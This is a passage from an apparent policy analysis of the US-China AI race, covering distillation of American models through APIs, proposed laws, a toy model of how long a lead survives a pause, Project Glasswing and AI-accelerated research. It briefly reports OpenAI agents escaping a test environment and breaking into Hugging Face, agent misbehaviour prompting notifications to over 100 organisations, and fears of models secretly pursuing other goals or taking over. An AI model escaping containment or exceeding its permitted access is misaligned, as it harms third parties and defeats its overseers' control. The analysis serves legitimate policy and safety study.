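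O'Shei objects that users pay for the hidden reasoning and need it to supervise agents. If an agent is about to delete the wrong database, its reasoning may be the first sign of trouble. The customer, who could stop the agent, can't read that reasoning, although OpenAI can. Hiding the reasoning to protect the time available for safety work therefore makes some everyday safety work harder.

The surest defence is to sell the strongest models only to known customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Rivals then get very little from the model until its general release. In the meantime, the company gives up sales, and researchers who aren't on the approved list can't test the model. Most of the lost revenue would come from legitimate customers, because refusing the copiers loses little money. At Kimi K3's prices, all the text covered by Anthropic's February report would have cost at most about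 $6 million.

Restrictions can also damage allies' trust. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) notes that an executive order of 2 June had ruled out compulsory licensing before a model's release. The Commerce Department's licence order to Anthropic came ten days later and made no exception for allies. The department soon relented, but the episode gave foreign customers a reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model in reserve, because the US government cannot switch off a model they have already downloaded.

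### Sharing warnings

A Chinese developer can buy answers from several American companies at once, so each company sees only part of the campaign. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about such campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Fudan University cites a Bloomberg report on the arrangement.

CNAS wants the forum to share hashes, which are short codes computed from suspicious prompts. If OpenAI and Google find matching hashes, they can suspect a common source without showing each other what their customers wrote. Internet companies already use a similar method to find terrorist material. Sharing hashes works best when campaigns reuse prompts.

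The forum had large gaps when CNAS examined it in June. Elon Musk's xAI wasn't a member, and the forum didn't cover services such as OpenRouter, which pass each request to one of many models and often hide the original customer from the model's owner.

Cloud companies add to the difficulty because they serve the same models on their own machines. When someone uses Claude through Amazon, the request goes to Amazon, which promises customers not to share their prompts or the answers with the model's developer. A bank that sends confidential documents to Claude has good reason to want that promise kept. Cloud companies also have less reason than Anthropic to protect Claude's lead, since they earn money from whichever models customers choose, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot's.

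The law also makes companies cautious about sharing information. Competition law may restrict cooperation between rivals, and the Stored Communications Act limits what providers may disclose about their customers. The act makes an exception for disclosures that protect a provider's own rights or property, but it is unclear whether this covers warnings shared across the industry. CNAS recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance allowing companies to share technical warning signs but not the content of prompts.

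Sharing warnings also does no good if the company that receives them can't act on them, and copiers can move to whichever provider has the weakest defences. Moonshot reportedly switched to Google's models, which apparently became the easier target even though Google helped found the forum and joined the information sharing.

### What Washington has done

The table lists the main federal measures, as described by CNAS, by IAPS and by Johnson (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

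| Measure | What it does or would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 memorandum | Promises companies information about copiers and advice on defences | Issued in April; specifies no penalties |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Would have officials identify copiers and sellers of fraudulent accounts, and consider penalties | Approved 43–0 by a House committee in April; not yet law |
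| AI Cyber Defense Act | Would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on distillation from four countries, including China | Unveiled in October; not yet law |
| Remote Access Security Act | Would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of controlled technology | Before Congress |
| Entity List | Requires a licence to supply listed companies with American-controlled goods | No publicly reported listing for distillation |

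The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, would protect only closed-source, American-owned models. The Commerce Department would name suspected copiers, a committee of officials would vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the president could choose to impose sanctions, so no penalty would be automatic. The bill would cost the government only about $35 million through 2031, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

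In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass the bill and the administration to list Chinese developers. Later that month, the Commerce Department added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List because of the risk that they would divert advanced chips (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026).

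Listing Moonshot for distillation might not stop Anthropic from answering Moonshot's questions, because the Commerce Department doesn't treat API answers as controlled goods. The listing would make American companies check their customers more carefully and damage Moonshot's reputation. CNAS recommends an emergency order from the president to prohibit the service. The order would at first impose full sanctions on resellers and bar American companies from serving the Chinese developers. If the developers continued, they would face full sanctions too.

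CNAS also wants the State Department to press governments where resellers operate, particularly Hong Kong and Singapore. This could reach intermediaries that American companies can't. But friendly governments may resent having to police ordinary internet businesses to protect American companies' profits.

### Catching ordinary distillation by mistake

Nathan Lambert has warned against rules that would also restrict ordinary distillation. He argues that much of what people now call distillation is better described as using synthetic data, as the Fudan analysts note. The Allen Institute for AI used such methods for Olmo 3, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers distil its models with permission. A vague law that made universities and small companies ask lawyers whether they could train on a model's answers might harm American research more than it would harm Moonshot, which already ignores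 the rules.

NSTM-4 recognises that some distillation is legitimate, and the AI Cyber Defense Act would require NIST to first define what counts as an attack. H.R. 8283 has attracted more criticism. In *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* ("American bill against AI model theft raises concerns that it may hinder innovation"), the Taiwanese journalist He Yingchen (何映辰, 2026) reports objections that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of companies' terms of service. Those terms differ between companies and can change at any time, so a company could in effect rewrite the grounds for federal sanctions. Critics also worry that the government would publish a list of attackers based mainly on AI companies' accusations.

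They propose a narrower test that would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's abilities. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence in each case and to protect open-source and safety research explicitly. The test would cover the campaigns that Anthropic describes and exclude most university projects. It would miss a developer that collected answers through honestly registered accounts, but that seems acceptable.

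### Why closing half the gap may achieve little

A campaign can succeed even if it loses most of its answers. Lambert's upper estimate for the February campaigns was 400 billion tokens. If Anthropic had blocked 95% of that, the remaining 20 billion would have equalled the Allen Institute's whole dataset for Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning. Blocking 99% would have left 4 billion, more than half of the 6.4 billion that DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning, according to an Epoch AI estimate that CNAS cites. These token counts may understate the effect of good safeguards, which can concentrate on blocking the most valuable answers.

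Chinese developers also don't all need access. Suppose each of the six companies that the American agencies accused in September has a 30% chance of getting enough answers from a new American model. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1-0.7^6\approx 88\%.$$

If that company releases its weights, the others can use them, but they have to wait for the release and get only what the first company learned. The spread of open-weight models therefore prevents a complete cutoff, but most developers still face a delay.

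In the simple model, the follower closes 10% of the gap each month. If its own research runs at half the leader's speed, the lead settles at five months. If half of that 10% comes through APIs and the rest from other sources, such as published research, then blocking half of the API copying lengthens the lead to 6.7 months, and blocking all of it lengthens the lead to ten. Blocking the second half therefore adds 3.3 months, twice the 1.7 gained from the first. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a follower learns from several sources, because removing one lengthens the lead more when fewer others remain.

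### When a delay is enough

Even gaining 1.7 months may be worthwhile. Representative George Whitesides, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told CyberScoop that every month in which America prevents copying is a month gained for building safeguards. On this view, American companies don't need to stop all copying as long as they slow it down. They should probably focus more on delaying copying than on making it expensive, because even if the February campaigns had cost ten times as much, the total would have been at most $60 million. Companies that spend hundreds of millions on compute could probably afford that.

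The trouble at Z.AI is the best evidence so far that delay is possible, but it rests on one unnamed person's account. Z.AI also released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and says a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match models with two to three trillion. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes serious trouble for Chinese developers, but attributes it to restrictions on chips as well as on copying.

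Kevin Xu, writing in Interconnected, expects a complete cutoff to be only "a temporary setback", because Chinese suppliers of training data would eventually fill the gap. Until then, independent companies such as Moonshot would suffer more than large ones such as Alibaba, which have their own data. The Fudan analysts also expect a short-term shortage of good synthetic data, followed by faster innovation in China.

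Xu's distinction between independent companies and large ones looks weaker since Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest single campaign. Alibaba apparently found Claude's answers useful despite having plenty of its own data. Xu's main argument is stronger, because Chinese companies seem capable of collecting expert data. But he doesn't say how long the setback would last, and a strategy that needs only months could succeed before Chinese suppliers catch up.

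Representative Pat Harrigan, the bill's other sponsor, believes China is deliberately staying six to 12 months behind while spending only 5 to 10% as much as the United States. He fears that China will invest heavily and overtake American companies once their market falters. If he is right about China's intentions, cutting off the copying could lead China to invest sooner.

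## Whether the lead survives if the leader slows down

Published estimates of the American lead apply to a period when the leading companies are advancing about as fast as they can. If those companies paused, a six-month lead might last much longer than six months, or it might vanish sooner. In a post of 1 December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that today's gap matters less for planning a slowdown than the gap that would exist if American companies slowed down. They consider a scenario in which no deal with China is possible and American companies slow down anyway.

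Whether the lead survives a slowdown depends on where Chinese progress comes from. Chinese labs would keep improving their models with Chinese chips, researchers and data whatever Anthropic and OpenAI did, but they couldn't copy a new Claude that Anthropic hadn't built. Among the American sources of Chinese progress, tilmanr and Schaeffer focus most on distillation, because it plausibly contributes a lot and American companies can do something about it.

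### Why slowing America might slow China

People sometimes say both that Chinese developers owe their progress to American models and that China will take over if America slows down. The blogger mtslive points out that these claims seem to be in tension. If Chinese progress follows American progress, American companies could slow everyone down by slowing themselves, without a treaty. Chinese developers would be like Gastfriend's wakeboarder, who can't overtake the boat by holding on to the rope. mtslive calls this argument speculation and accepts that Chinese labs have invented several techniques that American labs now rely on.

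Helen Toner made a similar argument in Foreign Affairs in 2023, when American politicians were first debating whether to regulate large language models. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the argument as being that Chinese language models relied heavily on American research and technology, so fears that regulation would give China the lead were overblown. Chinese models have come much closer to American ones since then, but that doesn't show that they rely less on American work.

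Amodei has moved towards this view, though he gives a different reason. In early 2025 he told ChinaTalk that the argument that China will jump ahead if America slows down was "absolutely correct", and he looked to export controls to give America a margin. In September 2026 he wrote that coordinated pacing could give companies time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead. Chip controls could make both statements true. So could a rival's dependence on copying, because slowing the leader would then also slow the rival, partly serving the same purpose as the controls.

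mtslive also suggests that American companies could release new abilities more slowly without slowing their internal research nearly as much. That would protect the lead, since rivals can copy only what is on sale. But it would do little about the dangers that worry Amodei most. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after escaping from a test environment, and recursive self-improvement also happens inside the companies. A slowdown that addresses those dangers has to slow internal research, which puts the real lead at risk.

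### Two rivals that look equally close

The equation for a capped lead, with invented numbers, can show how much the follower's dependence on the leader matters. If we measure capability in months of American progress at today's pace, the frontier currently advances by 12 months a year. The gap $D$ then changes by $g-h-kD$ a year, where $g$ is the leader's pace, $h$ is the pace of the follower's own research and $k$ is the rate at which the follower learns from the leader. For now, we assume that all of this learning is leakage through APIs.

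An independent rival might advance by six months a year through its own research and have a leakage rate of 1. A dependent rival might manage only two months a year by itself but have a leakage rate of 1.67. While the leader advances at full speed, both settle about six months behind, since $(12-6)/1$ and $(12-2)/1.67$ both come to about 6. That is close to the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI measured for Chinese models. Both rivals also improve as fast as the leader, so their test scores would look the same.

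Now suppose the leader stops. Setting $g$ to zero and solving for the moment when a gap that starts at $D_0$ reaches zero gives

$$t=\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(1+\frac{kD_0}{h}\right).$$

The independent rival catches up in about eight months and the dependent one in about 13. Both take longer than six months because each has less to learn from the leader as it gets closer. If leakage ends on the day the leader stops, each rival has only its own research and catches up in $D_0/h$, which is 12 months for the independent rival and 36 for the dependent one.

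| What the leader does | Independent rival | Dependent rival |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at full speed | Stays 6 months behind | Stays 6 months behind |
| Stops | Catches up in 8 months | Catches up in 13 months |
| Stops, and ends half the leakage | Catches up in 10 months | Catches up in 18 months |
| Stops, and ends all the leakage | Catches up in 12 months | Catches up in 36 months |
| Halves its pace | Gap shrinks towards zero | Gap settles near 2.4 |
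| Halves its pace, and ends all the leakage | Stays 6 months behind | Falls behind by 4 more months a year |

A rival that depends on leakage can stay close behind the leader, but its progress will slow if the leader pauses or stops the copying. Leakage still hurts the leader, because the rival would be further behind without it. But if two rivals are equally far behind, the leader can pause for much longer without losing its lead to the one that copies more. The difference is largest if the leader can also stop the copying.

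The lead is usually measured in calendar time, which would be misleading during a pause. Six months after the leader stopped, with leakage continuing, the dependent rival would be only 1.9 months of progress behind, a gap two thirds smaller than when the pause began. But the lead in calendar time would have grown. The rival's best model would match an American model from 7.9 months earlier, because the leader would have made no progress for six of those months.

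In the model, the leader can also regain the lead it loses during a short pause. Once it returns to full speed, the gap widens back towards six months. The leader recovers half the loss in about eight months against the independent rival and about five against the dependent one. This assumes that the rival hasn't overtaken the leader in the meantime or learned to do more of its own research.

### How much slowing the lead could pay for

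Many safety measures would hardly slow the leader. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* compares a roughly tenfold American advantage in compute with safety demands that might affect the race by 1 or 2%. If those demands slowed the leader by 2%, the gap in the model would shrink by four to seven days.

The proposals in Amodei's second essay would slow the leader more, but still not by much. One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company couldn't use a significantly stronger new model to improve the next ones. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. A 14-day period, which Anthropic has agreed to try, would delay them by about two weeks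 and four weeks respectively if it stayed in force throughout. Delaying one pre-training run by six weeks would add only two or three days, because the company would continue its other research. These are median estimates from a model with a lot of uncertainty, but all of the delays are shorter than a six-month lead.

Leakage could make a waiting period less useful. An American law can't make a Chinese developer wait, so if a company sold its new model during that period, the developer could buy answers and train on them before the company itself could use the model for research. Delaying the sale until the period ended would avoid this, but the company would lose some revenue.

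Avi Parrack of Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the American lead could survive a larger slowdown. He defines pacing as running research below full speed while continuing to deploy AI, for example by capping the compute that companies use for research. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which may make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The speed advantage is smaller than the compute advantage because some research can't be done in parallel. The American lab could therefore match the Chinese lab's research speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety and security, or use twice as much compute for research as the Chinese lab and still extend its lead.

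Parrack's ratio of 1.9 is almost the same as the leader's advantage over the independent rival, so the model offers a rough check. If the leader slows to that rival's own pace, its six-month gap holds if leakage ends and shrinks towards zero if it continues. If speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, as his figures imply, using twice the rival's compute makes research 1.4 times as fast. The gap then settles at about 2.5 months with leakage and grows by 2.5 months a year without it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by distilling models or by stealing weights and secrets. His plan depends on stopping that, and he sees the time to improve security as one of the benefits of slowing down.

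He also doubts that pacing would slow development much. OpenAI has lost weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has had to notify more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. More careful work might have avoided some of those delays. This is plausible for OpenAI, but whichever American company is ahead sets the frontier, and one company's accidents needn't delay the others.

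Lifland wants far more time than any of these proposals would provide. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is far too short for that. The model's results mostly support this view. Even against the dependent rival, with no leakage at all, a full stop could last only three years. A slowdown could last longer. With the leak closed, the leader could keep its six-month gap by advancing at the rival's pace. Progress that now takes the leader a year would then take six years against the dependent rival, or two against the independent one.

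Lifland would use that approach only as a fallback. He would first pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Only if that failed, and China seemed determined to race, would he have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. In the model, if research stopped for six months of talks while leakage continued, the remaining lead would be 1.3 months over the independent rival and 1.9 months over the dependent one. That would put American negotiators in an uncomfortable position if the talks then broke down.

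### Which rival China resembles

China probably falls somewhere between the two. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts see training on American models as only one explanation for the narrowing gap, and points to the Chinese labs' efficiency. AI Proem passes on a more specific account, in which the other companies start from DeepSeek's open base model and make up the remaining difference in post-training once they can get the right inputs.

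If that account is right, an American slowdown would affect some companies differently from others. Companies that build on DeepSeek's releases would still have them, but would run short of new answers from American models for post-training. DeepSeek matters more than its share of users suggests, because these companies rely on its research. But American agencies allege that DeepSeek also distils American models, so outsiders can't tell how fast it would advance on its own.

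Research on economic growth gives a reason to doubt that a rival can be very good at copying and very bad at research. In *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (2002), Benhabib and Spiegel extended Nelson and Phelps's older model, in which countries gain more from the technological leader the further behind they are and the more skilled their people are. Using data on many countries from 1960 to 1995, they found more support for a version in which countries with too few skilled people fall further behind. Skilled people help a country both to invent and to adopt what others invent. Engineers who can make good use of Claude's answers can probably also do a fair amount without them, so the real China is likely to be more independent than the dependent rival described here.

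The size of the gap can't settle the question, because with either rival, cutting the leakage rate by a third in the model produces the nine-month gap that Ahmed reports as possible. How quickly the gap widens is more informative. If all leakage ended while the leader continued at full speed, the independent rival would be 12 months behind after a year and the dependent one 16. If only half of it ended, they would be 8.4 and 9.4 months behind, and that one-month difference is smaller than the differences between today's estimates of the lead.

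With so little evidence, a government would be unwise to plan a pause that is safe only against the dependent rival. Suppose it paused for 13 months with leakage continuing, and China turned out to be the independent rival. China would catch up after eight months and be more than two months ahead by the end of the pause, even if it learned nothing more from American models.

### American help that would continue during a pause

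In the model, everything the rival gains from the leader runs out when the leader stops. Much of the American help on tilmanr and Schaeffer's list wouldn't run out. Smuggled Nvidia chips work just as well when Anthropic isn't training anything, so their contribution should count as part of the rival's own pace. Researchers who have returned from the United States keep what they know, and training environments bought from American suppliers can still train new models.

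Chinese engineers also use American models as assistants, and those models wouldn't get worse during a pause. Suppose the dependent rival gets two months of progress a year from these assistants and eight from copying. If the assistants remain available, it catches up with a stopped leader in about ten months instead of 13. Closing the APIs would take the assistants away too, but the rival could switch to open-weight models that are only somewhat worse.

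The rival also learns from the leader's published research, which API safeguards don't affect. The 12 and 36 months in the table hold only if all learning stops, which would require American companies and universities to keep their methods secret and their employees from changing jobs. If half of the learning comes from such sources, closing the APIs completely gives only 10 and 18 months. Secrecy would also hamper the safety work that a slowdown is meant to allow, because outside researchers couldn't check or build on it.

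Stolen weights would close the gap at once, however much the rival had depended on the leader. Theft does more damage during a pause, because the leader isn't building a newer model that would restore its lead. If the thief did little research of its own, the leader could restart and pull ahead again, but only if it had also stopped the other leaks. A stolen model that can do AI research would also speed up the thief's own research.

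### A rival that speeds up

The model also holds the rival's own pace constant. A Chinese government that saw the Americans stop might decide to concentrate its chips and researchers in one project. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China's total compute matters less than how much it can gather in at least one lab. It estimates that China has enough processors to match the roughly 100,000 in xAI's Memphis cluster, and possibly to keep up as American clusters grow to 300,000 or 500,000. Keeping up becomes harder if a single frontier model needs millions of processors by 2030, as CSIS expects on current trends.

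Suppose four equally large Chinese labs pooled their compute, and research speed again grew with the square root of compute. Their joint project would do research twice as fast as one lab alone. If the leader had stopped, the independent rival would catch up in about five months instead of eight, and the dependent one in nine instead of 13. One objection Parrack lists to his own argument is that China might pool its compute while the United States couldn't. American companies could respond by pooling theirs, though competition law and their rivalry would make that slower to arrange.

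Pooling chips would also have drawbacks for China. It would leave fewer chips for other companies and for running finished models, and one large project can commit everyone to the same mistake. Pooling would also be hard to hide, so American companies might notice in time to resume their earlier pace.

Chinese developers could also speed up without an order from Beijing. If American companies pause just before AI systems can do most AI research, Chinese developers will approach the same point during the pause. Chinese research may then become several times faster just when the gap is smallest. A company following Greenblatt and Larsen's plan, which calls for a pause at about this level of capability, would therefore have to track how fast its rivals' research was improving and be ready to restart well before their models caught up.

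## What a lead of a few months can buy

A leader that slows down without losing its lead still has to get something done with the months it gains. How much it can do depends on the work. AI research seems to be speeding up, but volunteers fixing old software can't work ten times faster just because AI has improved. The best-documented attempt to use a short lead is in computer security.

### Project Glasswing

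In spring 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. The company expected such abilities to spread before long, and didn't think anyone's safeguards were strong enough to prevent misuse. On 7 April it therefore launched Project Glasswing, which limited access to the programme's launch partners and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join.

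The clearest success was in securing the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found 271 security bugs, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, which would have taken well over a year at the 2025 rate of 20 to 30 a month.

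Exclusive access was only part of the reason. Mozilla had already built a system for finding bugs with Claude Opus 4.6, a model anyone could buy access to, and its monthly fixes had risen to 60–70 before April. Over 100 people then contributed code to the effort. Mozilla could also write the fixes and send them to users itself.

Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes similar progress at other companies. In the first month, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

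Open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, did far worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. By 22 May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that about nine in ten were real, though some were not serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

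The low number partly reflected the early date, but progress was still slow months later. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger almost five months into the project. It listed 202 fixes out of 26,153 findings. (Anthropic's dashboard gave 421 fixes, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two figures.) Fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer, because people have to check each one first. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

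Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models and complains that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. Mozilla's results suggest that the model made a difference, although Mozilla was also improving its own methods. But Schneier's doubt about the patches looks justified. Researchers usually give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, so a three-month lead allows about one round of fixes, which users still have to install.

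### How long the defenders had

Chinese developers matched different parts of Mythos Preview's ability at different times, starting with finding bugs. Security researchers considered Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, on par with Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. On 24 June the security company 360 announced what it called a domestic answer to Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), though this is the company's description of its own product.

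Moonshot took longer to catch up at carrying out long attacks, and in July its Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compares Moonshot's October model with Anthropic's from June. The two did about equally well on three new simulated networks, and neither completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 is the successor to Mythos Preview, so defenders had at most about seven months between the start of Glasswing and November, when anyone could download a model this good at such attacks.

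The head start in bug-finding was therefore less than three months. Anthropic wasn't selling Mythos Preview, so Z.AI couldn't buy the model's answers. Z.AI still matched some of the model's abilities, though it may have learned from older Claude models.

Glasswing suggests that a short lead is valuable mainly to organisations that can fix their own software quickly. The choice of model may matter less than who does the fixing. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. Doubling the American lead would have given open-source maintainers more time, but paying more people to check and repair the code might have helped them as much.

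### When progress speeds up

Recursive self-improvement may make each month of lead worth more. The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to interview researchers and study internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

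Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from this that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The effect on researchers must be larger, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Suppose progress used to come partly from better methods, at rate $s$, and partly from more training compute, at rate $c$. If compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total requires methods to improve faster by a factor of

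$$m=\frac{2(s+c)-c}{s}=2+\frac{c}{s}.$$

If the two contributed equally, $m$ is 3. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so in Cotra's simple model their own work has to go $m^2$, or nine, times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, she puts the initial requirement at four to nine times. She raises this to about ten today, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

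These figures may be too high. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. METR also says that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, estimates that the model's ability jumped by more than eight months' worth of progress in two months, but suggests that its unusual size could explain some of the jump. If so, the pace of progress may slow again.

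In September, before METR published its assessment, Epoch AI's JS Denain was sceptical that progress would soon become self-sustaining. In Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, he was most struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on Codex, the company's coding agent, had been doubling every month. Qi notes that Google has used its AlphaEvolve system to improve algorithms and computing infrastructure. Anthropic's American rivals are therefore speeding up their research too. There seems to be no comparable public measurement for a Chinese lab, but Chinese engineers have similar but somewhat weaker tools.

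If Chinese developers speed up just as the Americans did, but six months later, the lead stays at six months while the difference in ability grows. The table shows this difference in months of progress at the old pace. The last two rows are for a pace that doubles smoothly over the six months.

| American pace over the latest six months | What a six-month lead is worth, in months of old progress |
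|---|---|
| Same as before | 6 |
| Twice the old pace | 12 |
| Rises from twice to four times the old pace | 17 |
| Rises from four to eight times the old pace | 35 |

The lead could also grow longer if American companies' tools improve faster than their rivals'. Qi expects something like this because the companies are making their models harder to copy while using them more in their own research. But he says there isn't yet enough evidence of a lasting difference in research speed.

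Companies also use their best models before they sell them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the acceleration is clear only if one counts unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for three and a half months before anything comparable went on public sale. At twice the old pace, those months equal seven months of earlier progress. This lengthens the effective American lead, except to the extent that Chinese companies also hold back their best models.

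### Safety

Amodei believes the extra year or two he hopes to gain could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, though he gives no figure. A lead of three to 12 months is shorter than he asks for, so its value depends on how much of the benefit comes early.

Some useful work fits into a few months. METR's investigation took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Anthropic had two months to strengthen its safeguards between giving partners Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5. After the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, Anthropic needed less than three weeks to add safeguards that satisfied the department.

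Nobody has yet made an AI system trustworthy when it is smarter than the people checking it, so there is no good basis for saying whether that would take six months or ten years. If AI let safety researchers work ten times as fast, they could do two and a half years of work in three months. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence for faster research involves tasks with clear answers. Researchers have no clear answer to check against when they ask whether a model is secretly pursuing some other goal, and they would be relying on help from the models they are trying to check.

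The need may also come soon. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Lifland and colleagues now expect that an AI company will probably have systems in 2027 that it would prefer to its whole human research staff, and they say companies aren't on track to align them. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, thinks AI systems might take over within six to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, which could take longer than the lead lasts.

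A company also has to choose to use its lead for safety. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the current lead is going into safety.

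### Power

A lead of a few months has seldom decided a contest between great powers, because a country has to manufacture new weapons in quantity and train people to use them. Even when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949, the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded Berlin. A country that designs a better drone six months before its rival gains little if its factories take two years to produce it.

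In its paper on 2028, Anthropic argues that a government could field new AI abilities in targeting, hacking or controlling swarms of drones "in weeks, not years". This is plausible for hacking, which needs little new equipment. A government that had Mythos Preview to itself in April could have started looking for ways into foreign networks at once. Because networks are patched slowly, many of those ways in would have stayed open after its rivals caught up, so the effects of a short lead in hacking could outlast the lead itself. Better software for controlling swarms, however, helps only a country that already has the drones.

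Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to think that a few months could matter more in future. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suggests judging the speed of an AI takeoff partly by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. If AI made that progress ten times as fast, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at the old pace. Five years of better designs could be a serious military advantage if factories could also build them quickly. Many people who expect very capable AI soon doubt that it will change the physical world that fast.

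A lead of a few months would also be easier to lose. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies train an AI that can replace their researchers in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and might steal the weights too. With the weights, China could immediately put the same AI to work on research, using as many chips as it could spare.
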